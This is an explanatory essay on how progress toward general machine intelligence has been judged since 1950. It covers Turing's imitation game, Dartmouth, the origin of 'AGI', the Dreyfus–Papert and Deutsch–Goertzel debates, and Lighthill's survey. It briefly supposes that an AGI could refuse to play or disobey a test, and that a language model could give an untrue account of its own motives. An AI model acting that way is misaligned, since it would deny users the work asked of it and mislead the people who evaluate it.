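# Progress toward general machine intelligence since 1950: how it has been assessed

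## What Turing and the first AI researchers set out to build

General intelligence is the ability to do well across many kinds of mental task and to learn new ones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with that ability, usually measured against humans. Researchers disagree about the exact criterion, which is partly why they disagree about how far artificial intelligence (AI) has come since 1950. Some critics say the field has made no progress toward general intelligence, while other people say machines have already reached it.

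The goal goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing, who between 1948 and 1951 proposed building machines that learn and judging them by what they can do. Near the end of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". He gave no date for this, but he did give one for a more modest goal, and readers have often confused the two.

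### The imitation game

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to work with. The answer would depend on what people happen to mean by "machine" and "think", and he considered it absurd to settle the matter by opinion poll. He replaced the question with a game.

Turing's game has three players: a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C) of either sex, who sits in another room and knows the other two only as X and Y. C questions both to work out which is the man. A tries to make C answer wrongly. B tries to help C, and probably does best by telling the truth. Answers are typed so that C can't judge by voice. A machine then takes A's part, and Turing's new question is whether C will answer wrongly as often as when A is a man. Later in the paper, he gives B's part to a man. In the version most people know, the Turing test, the interrogator has to tell a machine from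 a human.

Typing the questions and answers also keeps physical appearance and abilities out of the test. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for failing in a beauty competition, any more than a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The interrogator may still raise almost any subject. In Turing's sample dialogue, the witness declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, takes half a minute to add 34957 and 70764, and finds a checkmate in one move after fifteen seconds. The witness gives the sum as 105621, which is a hundred too low. In *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), Bernardo Gonçalves interprets the error as Turing's own illustration that machines should be free to make mistakes, especially while they learn.

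Turing recognized that the imitation game puts machines at a disadvantage. A man pretending to be a computer would fail at once because his arithmetic would be slow and inaccurate. Likewise, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still imitate a person poorly. Turing called this objection very strong, but replied that it would not matter if a machine did play well. He therefore offered success as strong evidence of intelligence, but never claimed that failure proves its absence.

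Turing allowed only digital computers to play the imitation game. This restriction is less drastic than it looks, because a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states, given the right program. He called this property universality, and it means that nobody needs to design a new machine for each new job. In this sense general-purpose hardware already existed in 1950, but nobody had a program that would make it generally intelligent. Turing described the problem as "mainly one of programming".

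### What he predicted for the year 2000

Turing believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 to play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions.

Turing measured storage in binary digits, so the 10^9 in his forecast is 125 megabytes in today's units. That was some 6,000 times the capacity of the computer then running at Manchester, which held about 165,000 binary digits. He based the figure on estimates of the brain's capacity, which ran from 10^10 to 10^15. He favored the lower estimates and supposed that most of the capacity stored visual impressions and only a small fraction was used for the higher kinds of thinking. He noted that the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* came to 2 × 10^9.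 He thought 10^7 was practicable with the techniques of 1950 and that faster machines would probably not be needed.

A machine meets Turing's forecast if it misleads ordinary people in three out of ten five-minute conversations. An interrogator guessing at random would be wrong half the time. The forecast is an easier standard than the one at the start of the paper, where the interrogator must be wrong as often with the machine as with the man. It is also far easier than competing with people in all intellectual fields, so a computer could meet it without achieving most of what Turing hoped for.

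Turing also predicted that by the end of the century, ordinary usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that a person could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. He called all of this conjecture and admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for it. The only really satisfactory support, he wrote, would come from waiting until then and doing the experiment.

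Turing may not have wanted anyone to run the test. In both his articles on it, Gonçalves argues that the game was a thought experiment. Turing kept changing who plays B, and as soon as he had mentioned the experiment he turned to the research on learning machines that would have to come first. According to Gonçalves's *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), the emphasis on conversation was a concession to critics. Turing had been content with chess as a first testbed until Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi raised objections in 1949, and his critics dismissed chess as rule-following. Gonçalves also suggests that Turing chose an average interrogator because he would have expected experts to explain a machine's success away. Turing had observed in 1948 that people see little intelligence in behaviour they can explain and predict. That tendency is now called the AI effect: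 once a machine can do a task, people stop counting the task as a sign of intelligence.

This argument is persuasive about where Turing's interest lay. It is a weaker reason for dismissing practical trials, because people can check a forecast that specifies a judge, a time limit and a pass mark. They have since done so, and Gonçalves and others count the results as a pass for language models (neural networks trained to predict text).

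### The child machine

Turing set out his research programme in the last section of the 1950 paper, beginning with an estimate of how long it would take to write the necessary program by hand. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, he estimated, sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if none of their work had to be thrown away. That comes to roughly 10^9 digits, assuming all sixty work every day of the year. He concluded that a faster method seemed desirable.

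Turing proposed copying the way an adult mind develops. He attributed that mind to its state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He therefore suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and teaching it, rather than writing one that simulates an adult's. He hoped that a child's brain is something like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages, because the starting program would then be short. He guessed that teaching it would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

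The experimenter builds a child machine, tries to teach it and sees how well it learns. The experimenter then builds another with a changed design, compares the two, and repeats the process. Turing compared this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can also think of a change that will fix it.

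Turing proposed to begin teaching the machine with reward and punishment. It would be designed so that actions just before a punishment signal became less likely to recur, and actions just before a reward became more likely. But a pupil taught only this way can take in no more information than the number of signals it gets. A child learning a poem like this would have to guess the words and be punished for each wrong guess. The machine therefore also needs a language in which the teacher can give orders and state facts. These signals can teach it to obey orders in that language, after which it needs far fewer rewards and punishments. Turing left open whether to keep the child machine as simple as possible or give it a complete system of logical inference from the start.

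Turing had already tried some of this. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, he defined "unorganized machines", suggested that the cortex of a human infant is one, and described educating simple examples by reward and punishment. He took one of them to the point where its organisation resembled that of the ACE, a computer he had designed. A timeline in the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing* calls the report the first manifesto of AI. In the 1950 paper, he also mentioned an experiment with a child machine. He reported that it learned a few things, but he considered the teaching method too unorthodox to call the result a success.

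Turing valued learning for more than the labour it would save. In a 1951 lecture, which Gonçalves quotes, he granted that engineers could build a machine elaborate enough to do well in any given range of tests, but he did not think this would prove much. Such a machine would reveal its limits by repeating the same mistakes, unable to correct itself or be corrected. He would be much more impressed by a comparatively simple machine that developed through experience until it could handle a far greater range of situations. He added that choosing the experiences so as to force the machine into a structure the designer had planned would be cheating, almost as bad as hiding a man inside it.

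Gonçalves concludes that Turing's test excludes scripted programs such as ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built to show how readily people attribute intelligence to a machine. The rules do not exclude such programs, because the 1950 paper admits any digital computer with "an appropriate programme". But the lecture is good evidence that Turing would not have accepted them as proof.

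Turing gave two options for where to start teaching the machine. Many people favoured a very abstract activity, such as chess. The other option was to give the machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it to understand and speak English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. Turing thought legs and eyes were not essential, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can somehow communicate with each other. He did not know which option was right and thought that people should try both.

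### The Dartmouth proposal

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a funding proposal, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, in which McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for a two-month study by ten people in the summer of 1956. Their premise was the conjecture that researchers can, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence, including learning, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines that use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve kinds of problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these within the summer if the right people worked together.

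The proposal covers seven topics: automatic computers, the use of language, networks of artificial neurons, the efficiency of calculation, self-improvement, abstraction, and the role of randomness in creative thought. McCarthy and colleagues agreed with Turing about the main obstacle. They wrote that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small, but that the bigger problem was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". They also adopted his way of judging success. As Gonçalves notes, they defined the AI problem as getting a machine to behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human being.

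The Dartmouth conjecture was that a machine can simulate an ability once researchers have described precisely what the ability consists of. Turing expected machines to gain abilities that their makers could not fully describe. He wrote that a machine's teacher will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside the pupil, and he wanted the rules of his game to allow a machine whose makers could not satisfactorily explain how it worked. The difference is one of emphasis, since the Dartmouth list of topics included neural networks and self-improvement. It still affects how later progress is judged, because a researcher who holds to the conjecture will want an explanation of intelligence as well as a machine that has it.

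Correa da Silva (2025), in *Ethics through the Facets of Artificial Intelligence*, reads the proposal mainly as a scientific plan to explain intelligence by building working models of observable intelligent behaviour and testing them against the living originals. On his reading, the plan even rules out a "general intelligence" fully equivalent to those originals. That is hard to reconcile with the proposal's conjecture about every feature of intelligence, since a machine that simulated all of them would be general by any ordinary standard. His account of what followed is more useful. The seven headings grew into separate specialities, including natural language processing, automated reasoning and machine learning. Each produced tools that proved effective in engineering and business, often for purposes other than those researchers had made them for. By 2006, when leading researchers met again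 at Dartmouth to mark fifty years, the specialities had drawn attention away from the field's broader aims, and "AI" had come to mean the tools as well as the original inquiry.

### Why researchers wanted another word

Most of those tools are narrow AI, meaning systems, such as chess programs, built for one task or a small family of tasks. People who still wanted to build the kind of machine Turing had hoped for could no longer describe their goal simply as "AI".

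The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper on how new technologies might upset the military balance between states. Gubrud observed that computers already replaced human brains in many kinds of work, but that no general replacement existed yet, and he needed a term for one. He meant systems that rival or surpass the brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do essentially any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind, such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. The systems need not resemble a brain or be conscious. They would also have an advantage over human experts, because their owners could copy them instead of schooling each one for twenty years.

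The term did not spread from there. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about attempts to build machines with broad abilities at or above the human level. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would cause offence. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he e-mailed friends for alternatives and that Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates the coinage to 2001 and says that he did not know of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper some years later.

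One alternative was "strong AI", which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was using at the time. Goertzel objected to it for two reasons. It implied that existing systems were "weak AI", which he thought needlessly insulted their makers, since a system like Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, played chess well. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. "General intelligence" recalled the *g* factor of psychology, the common ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel never thought the new name was perfect, because no real system is good at everything, so "general" can only be a matter of degree, and Legg and a colleague had collected more than seventy definitions of "intelligence".

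Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial general intelligence*, presented the term as a name for a previously unnamed body of work. This work differed from "run-of-the-mill" AI research in its explicit aim of engineering general intelligence in the short term. As Burnell and colleagues report their definition, an AGI has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, solves varied and complex problems in varied settings, and can learn to solve problems that it did not know about when it was created. Gubrud's definition instead depended on whether a system could take over people's jobs. A machine trained in advance for every existing job could meet Gubrud's standard, but it would fail Goertzel and Pennachin's if it could not learn a new one.

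### Four kinds of progress

People who ask whether AI has moved toward general intelligence may therefore have quite different things in mind. Four of them need separate names.

One kind of progress is depth, or better performance on a set task. Deep Blue, for example, played chess at the highest level, but the work that made it stronger did not enable it to do anything else.

Progress can also mean greater breadth, the number of different kinds of task a system can do. Turing's imaginary witness has breadth but very little depth. It can talk about poetry, do sums and play chess, but a pocket calculator would do the sums better. Burnell and colleagues follow an earlier framework from their company, Google DeepMind, in treating capability and generality as separate dimensions and asking for a high level of both.

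Progress can also mean better learning of unfamiliar tasks. This is a matter of skill-acquisition efficiency, or how little experience a system needs to master something it was not prepared for. If two programs become equally good at a new card game, one after ten hands and the other after ten million, the first is a much better learner. Turing proposed to compare how well machines learn when he described trying one child machine after another. A system can handle more tasks without becoming a better learner, because its builders can always prepare it for more of them. Gonçalves made a similar argument in 2024. He credited the neural networks behind language models with human-like conversation but judged their learning efficiency "still very low", though he gave no measurement for it.

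The last is a better understanding of how intelligence works, which was the route to everything else under the Dartmouth conjecture. Work on language shows how performance can improve without that understanding. According to Correa da Silva, researchers at first tried to understand human language and to build useful tools in the process. That work was gradually displaced by statistical methods, which exploit patterns in how words occur together and gave results on practical tasks with little emphasis on understanding language. Gonçalves replies that the success of these methods is a discovery, since it shows that a machine can master language from patterns of use, without hand-written rules. He has a point, but knowing that a method works still leaves open how the trained system does it and whether people do it the same way.

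Understanding can also come before performance. In 1950 Turing could fully explain why one digital computer can do the work of any other, but no computer then in existence could have played its part in the imitation game for five minutes.

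## Arguments that the field has made no progress toward general intelligence

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, believes that nothing essential changed in the sixty years after 1950, when Turing had a universal computer but no program that would make it intelligent. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he wrote that the field of AGI had "made no progress whatever during the entire six decades of its existence". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reached a similar conclusion in 1965, for quite different reasons.

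"No progress" can mean that nobody has built an AGI, which hardly anyone disputed in 2012. It can also mean that researchers understand general intelligence no better than Turing did, or that their systems are no closer to general intelligence because the work that improves them leads in a different direction. One of these claims can be true while the others are false. Farmers bred better cattle for centuries without knowing any genetics, so a lack of understanding does not prove a lack of progress. Dreyfus argued mainly that the work was going in the wrong direction. Deutsch argued that nobody understood the problem, and inferred that the systems were no closer to general intelligence.

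### Dreyfus and the man in the tree

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) reviewed a decade of work on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and repeatedly found early success followed by unexpected difficulty. Translation was his clearest example. By 1954 researchers had a mechanical dictionary that converted text one word at a time. Five government agencies spent about $16 million on translation over the next ten years, but nobody could make a computer use context to choose the right translation of a word. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had explained that people expected better because researchers had quickly solved many problems, which were the easy ones, and thought that only a few remained.

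The AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that on this definition the first man to climb a tree had made progress toward flying to the moon. Each branch brings the climber nearer to the moon, but no tree is tall enough, and climbing does not teach anyone to build a rocket. Dreyfus later called this mistake the first-step fallacy, a name he credited to Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to treat an early success as the first step on a path without knowing that the path reaches the goal.

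The comparison shows that such a mistake is possible. To show that AI researchers were making it, Dreyfus needed an argument about computers, which he put forward in 1965 and expanded in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). It goes roughly like this:

1. A digital computer can work only with information that somebody has made explicit, as separate facts with fixed meanings and exact rules for using them.
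2. Everyday life requires people to judge which facts matter and what things mean in context, and nobody can write that judgment down as a complete set of facts and rules.
3. Programs have done well only at tasks that need little or no such judgment.
4. Success at those tasks is therefore not a first step toward everyday intelligence, however good the programs become.

Most of the dispute concerns the first two premises. Dreyfus supported the second with the example of betting on a horse race. A bettor usually considers the horse's age, jockey and past results, and a program could do the same, perhaps better than the average handicapper. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just had a fight with the owner. A program that checks every fact that could matter will never finish, while one that sticks to a short list will sometimes miss the fact that decides the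 race.

Dreyfus argued that adding a second program to pick out what is relevant would lead to a regress. The second program would need its own way of telling essential from inessential, so it would need a third, and so on until a human programmer made the distinction. He thought people avoid this regress because they often start with only a vague sense that something is wrong and discover what they need while dealing with it.

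He also found a circularity in language, where the meaning of a word depends on its context and the context depends on the meanings of the words in it. "Danger" in chess is circular in the same way. Whether a piece is in danger depends on who is ahead, who is attacking and whether a forced mate is possible, and a programmer who tries to define those things precisely will eventually have to mention pieces in danger. A human player defines danger only as precisely as the position requires.

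Dreyfus also thought that people's reports of their own thinking supported his view. One chess player, whose comments AI researchers had recorded, first noticed that his opponent's rook was undefended and only then worked through possible moves. Players consider fewer than a hundred positions per move, so Dreyfus did not believe that this player had found the rook by checking every piece. He suggested that players remain dimly aware of the whole board, and that this awareness draws their attention to a promising area before they start working through moves.

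Dreyfus thought that digital computers had a limit and that they were close to it. His argument did not depend on a soul, since he accepted that the brain is a physical device that produces intelligence. He also allowed that a future machine might be intelligent if it were not digital.

### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert worked on AI at MIT, where Dreyfus taught philosophy. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) accused Dreyfus of getting almost all his facts wrong. The memo is often rude, but several of its objections are good.

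Human bettors, like the program in Dreyfus's racetrack example, don't consider every relevant fact. A bettor who hasn't heard about the horse's allergy loses money just as the program does. Dreyfus had shown that a program will sometimes do worse than some intelligent person, but this is true of every person too. Papert argued that Dreyfus's proof works only if "intelligence" means a superhuman kind that never misses anything, while his attack on AI research matters only if it means the ordinary kind. This refutes the claim that machine intelligence is impossible because there are infinitely many facts. It doesn't explain how to make a program pick out relevant facts as well as an ordinary person does, which nobody knew how to do in 1968.

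Papert dismissed the chess player's report. He argued that how thinking feels does not show how a machine must get the same result, and that it reveals little even about the brain. For example, when he looked at a clear blue sky, he saw no trace of the separate cells in his retina.

Papert also objected that Dreyfus asked only yes-or-no questions, such as whether computers can play chess, and ignored quantities. Dreyfus had treated checkers as a game that computers could master by examining possible moves, and chess as a game with too many possibilities for that. Papert gave plausible figures of about 7 legal moves in a typical checkers position and about 30 in chess. Looking six moves ahead then means examining some 118,000 sequences in checkers and 729 million in chess. That difference is enormous, but a faster machine can overcome a difference of this kind. Papert asked what a computer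 with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do, and complained that Dreyfus had judged all digital computers by the "puny machines" of their first decade.

Papert said that Dreyfus had no way of measuring stagnation. He compared AI with aviation, whose pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes. By the 1960s the engineers solving the problems of supersonic flight could not have built an aeroplane by themselves, yet nobody concluded that aviation had stalled. In the same way, Papert argued, an outsider who judges each AI researcher by how much intelligence he has personally put into a machine will mistake specialisation for failure. The comparison holds only in part, because the aviation engineers already had aeroplanes that flew and so knew that their specialised problems were the right ones, which AI researchers did not know about theirs.

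Chess gave both sides more concrete evidence to argue about. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no program could play "even amateur chess", and had described a ten-year-old novice beating one in 1960. Papert arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, which beat him easily. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing chess programs as they were in 1965, not making a prediction. But he had also written that the boundary was near, and Papert asked what that could now mean. Papert argued that if Greenblatt's program was a significant advance, Dreyfus's way of locating boundaries was unreliable. If it was not significant because it had yet to win the world championship, the "near" boundary might lie beyond the ability of most people.

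Deep Blue settled the argument about chess in 1997 by beating the reigning world champion. Faster search and better evaluation of positions had taken chess programs in stages from terrible play to the best in the world. Dreyfus had allowed that only experiments could show how far such methods would go, and he turned out to be wrong about chess. But the improvement, though continuous, was limited to chess. Chess programs may still have been a tree in his sense, because nobody could reach general intelligence by improving them.

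### Systems that learn

Learning systems give reason to doubt the first premise of Dreyfus's argument. A neural network on a digital computer consists of explicit numbers that set the strengths of the connections between simple units. Nobody writes these numbers down in advance. Training adjusts them until the network gives the right outputs for a set of examples, and often nobody can say what a particular number stands for. The computer still handles only exact symbols, as Dreyfus said it must, but no programmer has to state the rules for judging what is relevant. Papert had seen the confusion in 1968, when he wrote that a symbol can be perfectly definite as an object in a program and still stand for something indefinite.

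Dreyfus came to accept much of this. In 1988, he and his brother Stuart compared rule-based AI with neural networks in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*. They wrote that rule-based AI seemed to be failing because its practitioners falsely assumed that every area of life has a theory behind it. Researchers who built neural networks did not need that assumption. If the networks succeeded, their success might show that people too behave intelligently without having a theory of the world. This is a large concession, because it means that the 1965 argument cannot rule out a digital computer that learns.

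The brothers still expected networks to have trouble, mainly with generalisation. A network has to treat new cases as it learned to treat old ones of the same type, but there can be more than one way to decide which cases are of the same type. For example, an intelligence test might ask for the next number after 2, 4 and 8. The answer 16 continues a doubling sequence, and 14 continues one in which the gaps grow by two. Both are correct, but people can agree on an answer because they share a sense of which one is more natural. A network's designer can impose that preference by restricting the patterns the network can learn. Dreyfus and Dreyfus argued that the intelligence then belongs to the designer, and that the network will lack the common sense to adapt when the context changes. They suggested that a network might not generalise as people do unless it had human needs, desires and emotions,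 and a body that can get hurt.

This was a reasonable criticism of the small networks of 1988, but it fits language models less well. The designers of a language model train one network on a vast amount of human writing, rather than choosing a permitted family of answers for each task. That writing is full of people's judgments about what is relevant and what follows from what, so a network might learn much of our sense of the natural answer from it without sharing our needs. Experiments are needed to determine whether it learns enough to cope with truly unfamiliar situations.

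Dreyfus's strongest claim of 1965 has already proved false. He listed translating natural languages and recognizing varied and distorted patterns among the activities that were "totally intractable" for digital computers. In *What Can Computers Do Now?*, a reassessment of his work, Schuering and Schmid credit deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on digital computers, with solving image and text tasks at human level.

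Whether general intelligence requires a body is harder to settle. Chen and colleagues, who conclude that current language models already have general intelligence, reply that people would credit an alien with intelligence even if it spoke to them only by radio. A critic in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* objects that a body matters because an intelligent creature has to receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it. That seems right, but it makes the requirement easier to meet, because a program that acts on a computer, receives the results and changes its approach gets feedback of a kind.

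Most of the programs that Dreyfus reviewed were probably not first steps toward general intelligence, because language models owe far more to neural networks than to the hand-written rules of the 1950s and 1960s. At the end of his paper, he remarked that people did eventually make gold from lead, but only after they had given up alchemy and begun to study the nucleus of the atom. The comparison fits the later history of AI rather well, except that trainable networks did not come from outside the field. Turing and the Dartmouth group had both taken an interest in them. Researchers were following several approaches, and Dreyfus's case against one of them did not rule out the others.

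The first-step fallacy is also a limited objection, even where it applies. Someone who doesn't know the route to general intelligence can't tell whether a step lies on it. In 2012 Dreyfus wrote that there was no reason to think the field was making progress toward AI, which is a weaker claim than that it was making none.

### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch rejects Dreyfus's view of digital computers. He starts from the universality of computation, which he regards as a consequence of the laws of physics. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate the behavior of any physical object to any desired accuracy. Brains are physical objects, so some program would make an ordinary computer generally intelligent, and AGI must be possible. Dreyfus had granted something like this in principle but thought it useless in practice, since nobody knew the equations that describe the brain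 and no computer could solve them in a reasonable time. Deutsch's argument does not require anyone to simulate a brain. It establishes that a suitable program exists, but not how to find it.

Deutsch's next premise, in the Oxford Martin School essay, is that general intelligence is the ability to create new explanations, such as the explanation that apples fall because space-time is curved. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people arrive at explanations by guessing, which Popper called "conjecture", and then looking for faults in their guesses, rather than by extracting explanations from observations. Deutsch calls anything that can do this a person, whether it has a brain or runs on silicon, and he thinks it would have a person's rights. By his definition, a program that lacks even one mental ability characteristic of people is not an AGI.

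Deutsch claimed that nobody knew how conjecture works in enough detail to program it, so no one in 2012 was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. Faster computers don't help programmers who don't know what to run on them. He considered the obstacle philosophical because programmers must know what a program is supposed to do before they can write it, and for an AGI that requires a theory of how new knowledge arises. Few people in the field knew Popper's work, and Deutsch thought that without it they could not even begin to guess what an AGI must do. He compared the idea of a machine that turns rewards and punishments into ideas to treating infectious diseases by balancing the bodily humours. This criticism also counts against Turing's plan to start teaching his child machine with rewards and punishments.

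In an online discussion, *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, one reader protested that probabilistic graphical models, which represent how uncertain facts depend on one another, had been a very important advance. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch gives a reason to discount this sort of advance. Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, can choose between existing guesses or fine-tune them, but it cannot come up with a new one. He is right about the rule, but a program can get around this limit by combining the rule with another process that generates guesses.

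Deutsch expects the solution to be fairly small. He argues that humans can create explanations and apes can't, so the relevant information must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. A single idea might be enough, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever". This inference is shaky because a small genetic change can have a large effect by making more of something that already exists, such as brain tissue. The small genetic difference is therefore compatible with both Deutsch's missing idea and the view that apes and early computers had too little capacity.

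### Why he rejects tests of output

Programmers normally decide what counts as success and work toward it. A chess program, for example, succeeds if it wins. In the full version of his 2012 essay *Creative blocks*, Deutsch wrote that nobody can specify the distinctive ability of human brains the way programmers specify everything else a program does.

Deutsch gave his reason in 2019. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also refuse to play, decide halfway through to aim for the most interesting position, or invent a different game, so it has no fixed list of right outputs for given inputs. Testing whether it obeys instructions would measure the wrong thing, and testing whether it disobeys would be absurd, because a disobedient AGI might not take the test. He also criticizes the Turing test. It needs a judge who can think, and he sees no reason to think a program is closer to being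 a person because it keeps the judge unsure for longer.

Deutsch's argument is persuasive against defining AGI by a score, and it fits Turing's 1951 warning about machines built for a given range of tests. It is less persuasive as a reason to ignore outputs altogether. Nobody can inspect another person's conjectures directly, so people judge each other by what they say and do. Deutsch does not really deny this. He shares what he takes to be Turing's expectation that people will know an AGI when they see one, and adds only that this partial ability to recognise success won't help anyone build one.

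### Goertzel's reply, and evolution's

Ben Goertzel, whose book had helped establish the term AGI, replied to Deutsch in 2012 with more mundane explanations for the lack of results. He said that computers were still too weak, the field had little money, and the components of a mind were hard to integrate into one working system. He also denied that the philosophy had to come first. He thought engineers could build an intelligent machine without a finished theory of intelligence, just as painters make beautiful pictures without a theory of beauty.

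The three practical obstacles weaken Deutsch's inference from sixty years without an AGI. If an AGI needs a certain amount of computing power, researchers can pursue the right approach for decades without visible results. Goertzel's explanation has also held up fairly well. Computing power and funding have grown enormously since 2012, and AI systems have become far more capable, although the biggest gains came more from training single large networks than from integrating separately designed parts. Deutsch could accept all of this and still argue that the systems have gained the wrong capabilities for general intelligence.

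The analogy with painting is better than it first appears, but it depends on being able to recognise partial success. A painter can see that one corner of a half-finished picture is ugly and repaint it. Engineers could work the same way if a half-finished AGI looked recognisably better than nothing. If Deutsch is right that the ability to create explanations differs in kind from everything else that programs do, they would see no sign of progress until they had finished.

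Evolution is a more troublesome counterexample for Deutsch than painting, since it produced people who create explanations without any theory of how they do it. He considers whether researchers could repeat this by letting AGIs evolve from ape-like programs in a virtual world. He says that if the attempt succeeded, it would be the most immoral experiment in history, because nobody knows how to do it without causing vast suffering, but he does not say that it would fail. His objection may be an excellent reason to want the theory first, but it also amounts to admitting that someone might build an AGI without one.

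### Language models and quantum gravity

Deutsch has not changed his general position. *Knowledge Creation and Its Risks*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of one of his talks, states that "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI" and that, in programming terms, AI is the opposite of AGI. In his 2019 essay, he argued that chess programs improved because their makers confined them ever more narrowly to moves likely to win, and that all gains in AI had come from narrowing what programs could consider. An AGI, he argued, would need the whole space of ideas to be open to it.

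That account is hard to apply to language models. Training on general text enabled single programs to translate, write software and answer questions on thousands of subjects, so their breadth increased along with their performance. Further training to follow instructions does narrow their behaviour, and Deutsch now emphasises this obedience. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking does not consist of turning "prompts into output". He says that people choose their own motivations, and that we know they are general intelligences from the story of how they came to choose those motivations.

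In September 2025 Deutsch nevertheless agreed that one hypothetical achievement would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, The Decoder reports. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had proposed a case in which a future model, GPT-8, solves quantum gravity and can explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Physicists have been looking for a quantum theory of gravity for generations, because quantum mechanics and Einstein's theory of gravity do not fit together.

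This is more consistent with Deutsch's earlier view than it sounds. He had ruled out a fixed criterion that programmers could use as a target, and nobody has an established theory of quantum gravity to check an answer against. Physicists would have to criticise the proposed theory as they would a colleague's. The test can also only confirm general intelligence, not rule it out, since almost no human could pass it and Deutsch regards all humans as general intelligences.

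Some tension remains because the judges would receive both the theory and the story behind it as output. A language model can write a plausible account of its motives whether or not the account is true, and if someone at OpenAI had told it to work on quantum gravity, that person would have made the interesting choice. A record of what the system did before it settled on the problem would be better evidence than anything it said afterwards. For the same reason, even if the mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2026 were new and correct, Deutsch would still want to know who chose the problems and why.

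If a theory of quantum gravity would be strong evidence of general intelligence, a smaller discovery might be weaker evidence, and a series of better and better discoveries would look like progress. Deutsch can reject this only by holding that a system either can create explanations or cannot do so at all, which is the view he takes of people. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer noted that roughly one in five American adults scored at the lowest level in a literacy survey, where people cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they too could have created the theory of quantum computing. In Deutsch's theory, human brains can think anything that an AGI could, apart from limits of speed and memory. But if people with the full ability can achieve so little, modest achievements cannot show that a machine lacks it.

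Deutsch's case against present systems must depend on how they work, which few people claim to understand well. If general intelligence is all or nothing, the claim of "no progress" would remain true right up until someone achieved it. Deutsch himself thinks success might be a single idea away.

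## Assessments by governments and by the field's own researchers

Dreyfus and Deutsch reasoned from what they thought intelligence requires, whereas research funders usually want to know what researchers have achieved and whether to keep funding them. The best-known assessment of this kind is by the British mathematician Sir James Lighthill, who concluded in July 1972 that a general-purpose intelligent program seemed "as remote as ever". AI researchers disputed much of what he wrote, but over the next three decades some of the most eminent complained that their colleagues had stopped trying to build such a program.

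### Lighthill's survey

The Science Research Council, the main funder of university science in Britain, was receiving more and more applications for work on AI. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, wanted an outsider's opinion and approached Lighthill, who was famous for his work on fluid flow. Lighthill spent about two months reading the literature and consulting researchers in person and by letter. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) traces his expenses, which came to thirty-nine days at £12.60 a day. The council published his survey, with comments by four other scientists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). The contributors argued mostly about one of the three categories into which Lighthill had sorted the field.

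Category A was advanced automation, in which a machine takes over a particular human job, such as reading typescript, translating or assembling a product. Category C was the study of the central nervous system, in which researchers build computer models of the brain or mind and compare them with experimental results. Category B lay between them, and the letter stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". Lighthill used "robot" for any automatic device that mimics human abilities without doing a useful job, so a chess program counted as a robot even without an arm to move the pieces. He thought researchers justified category B mainly by what it could contribute to the other two.

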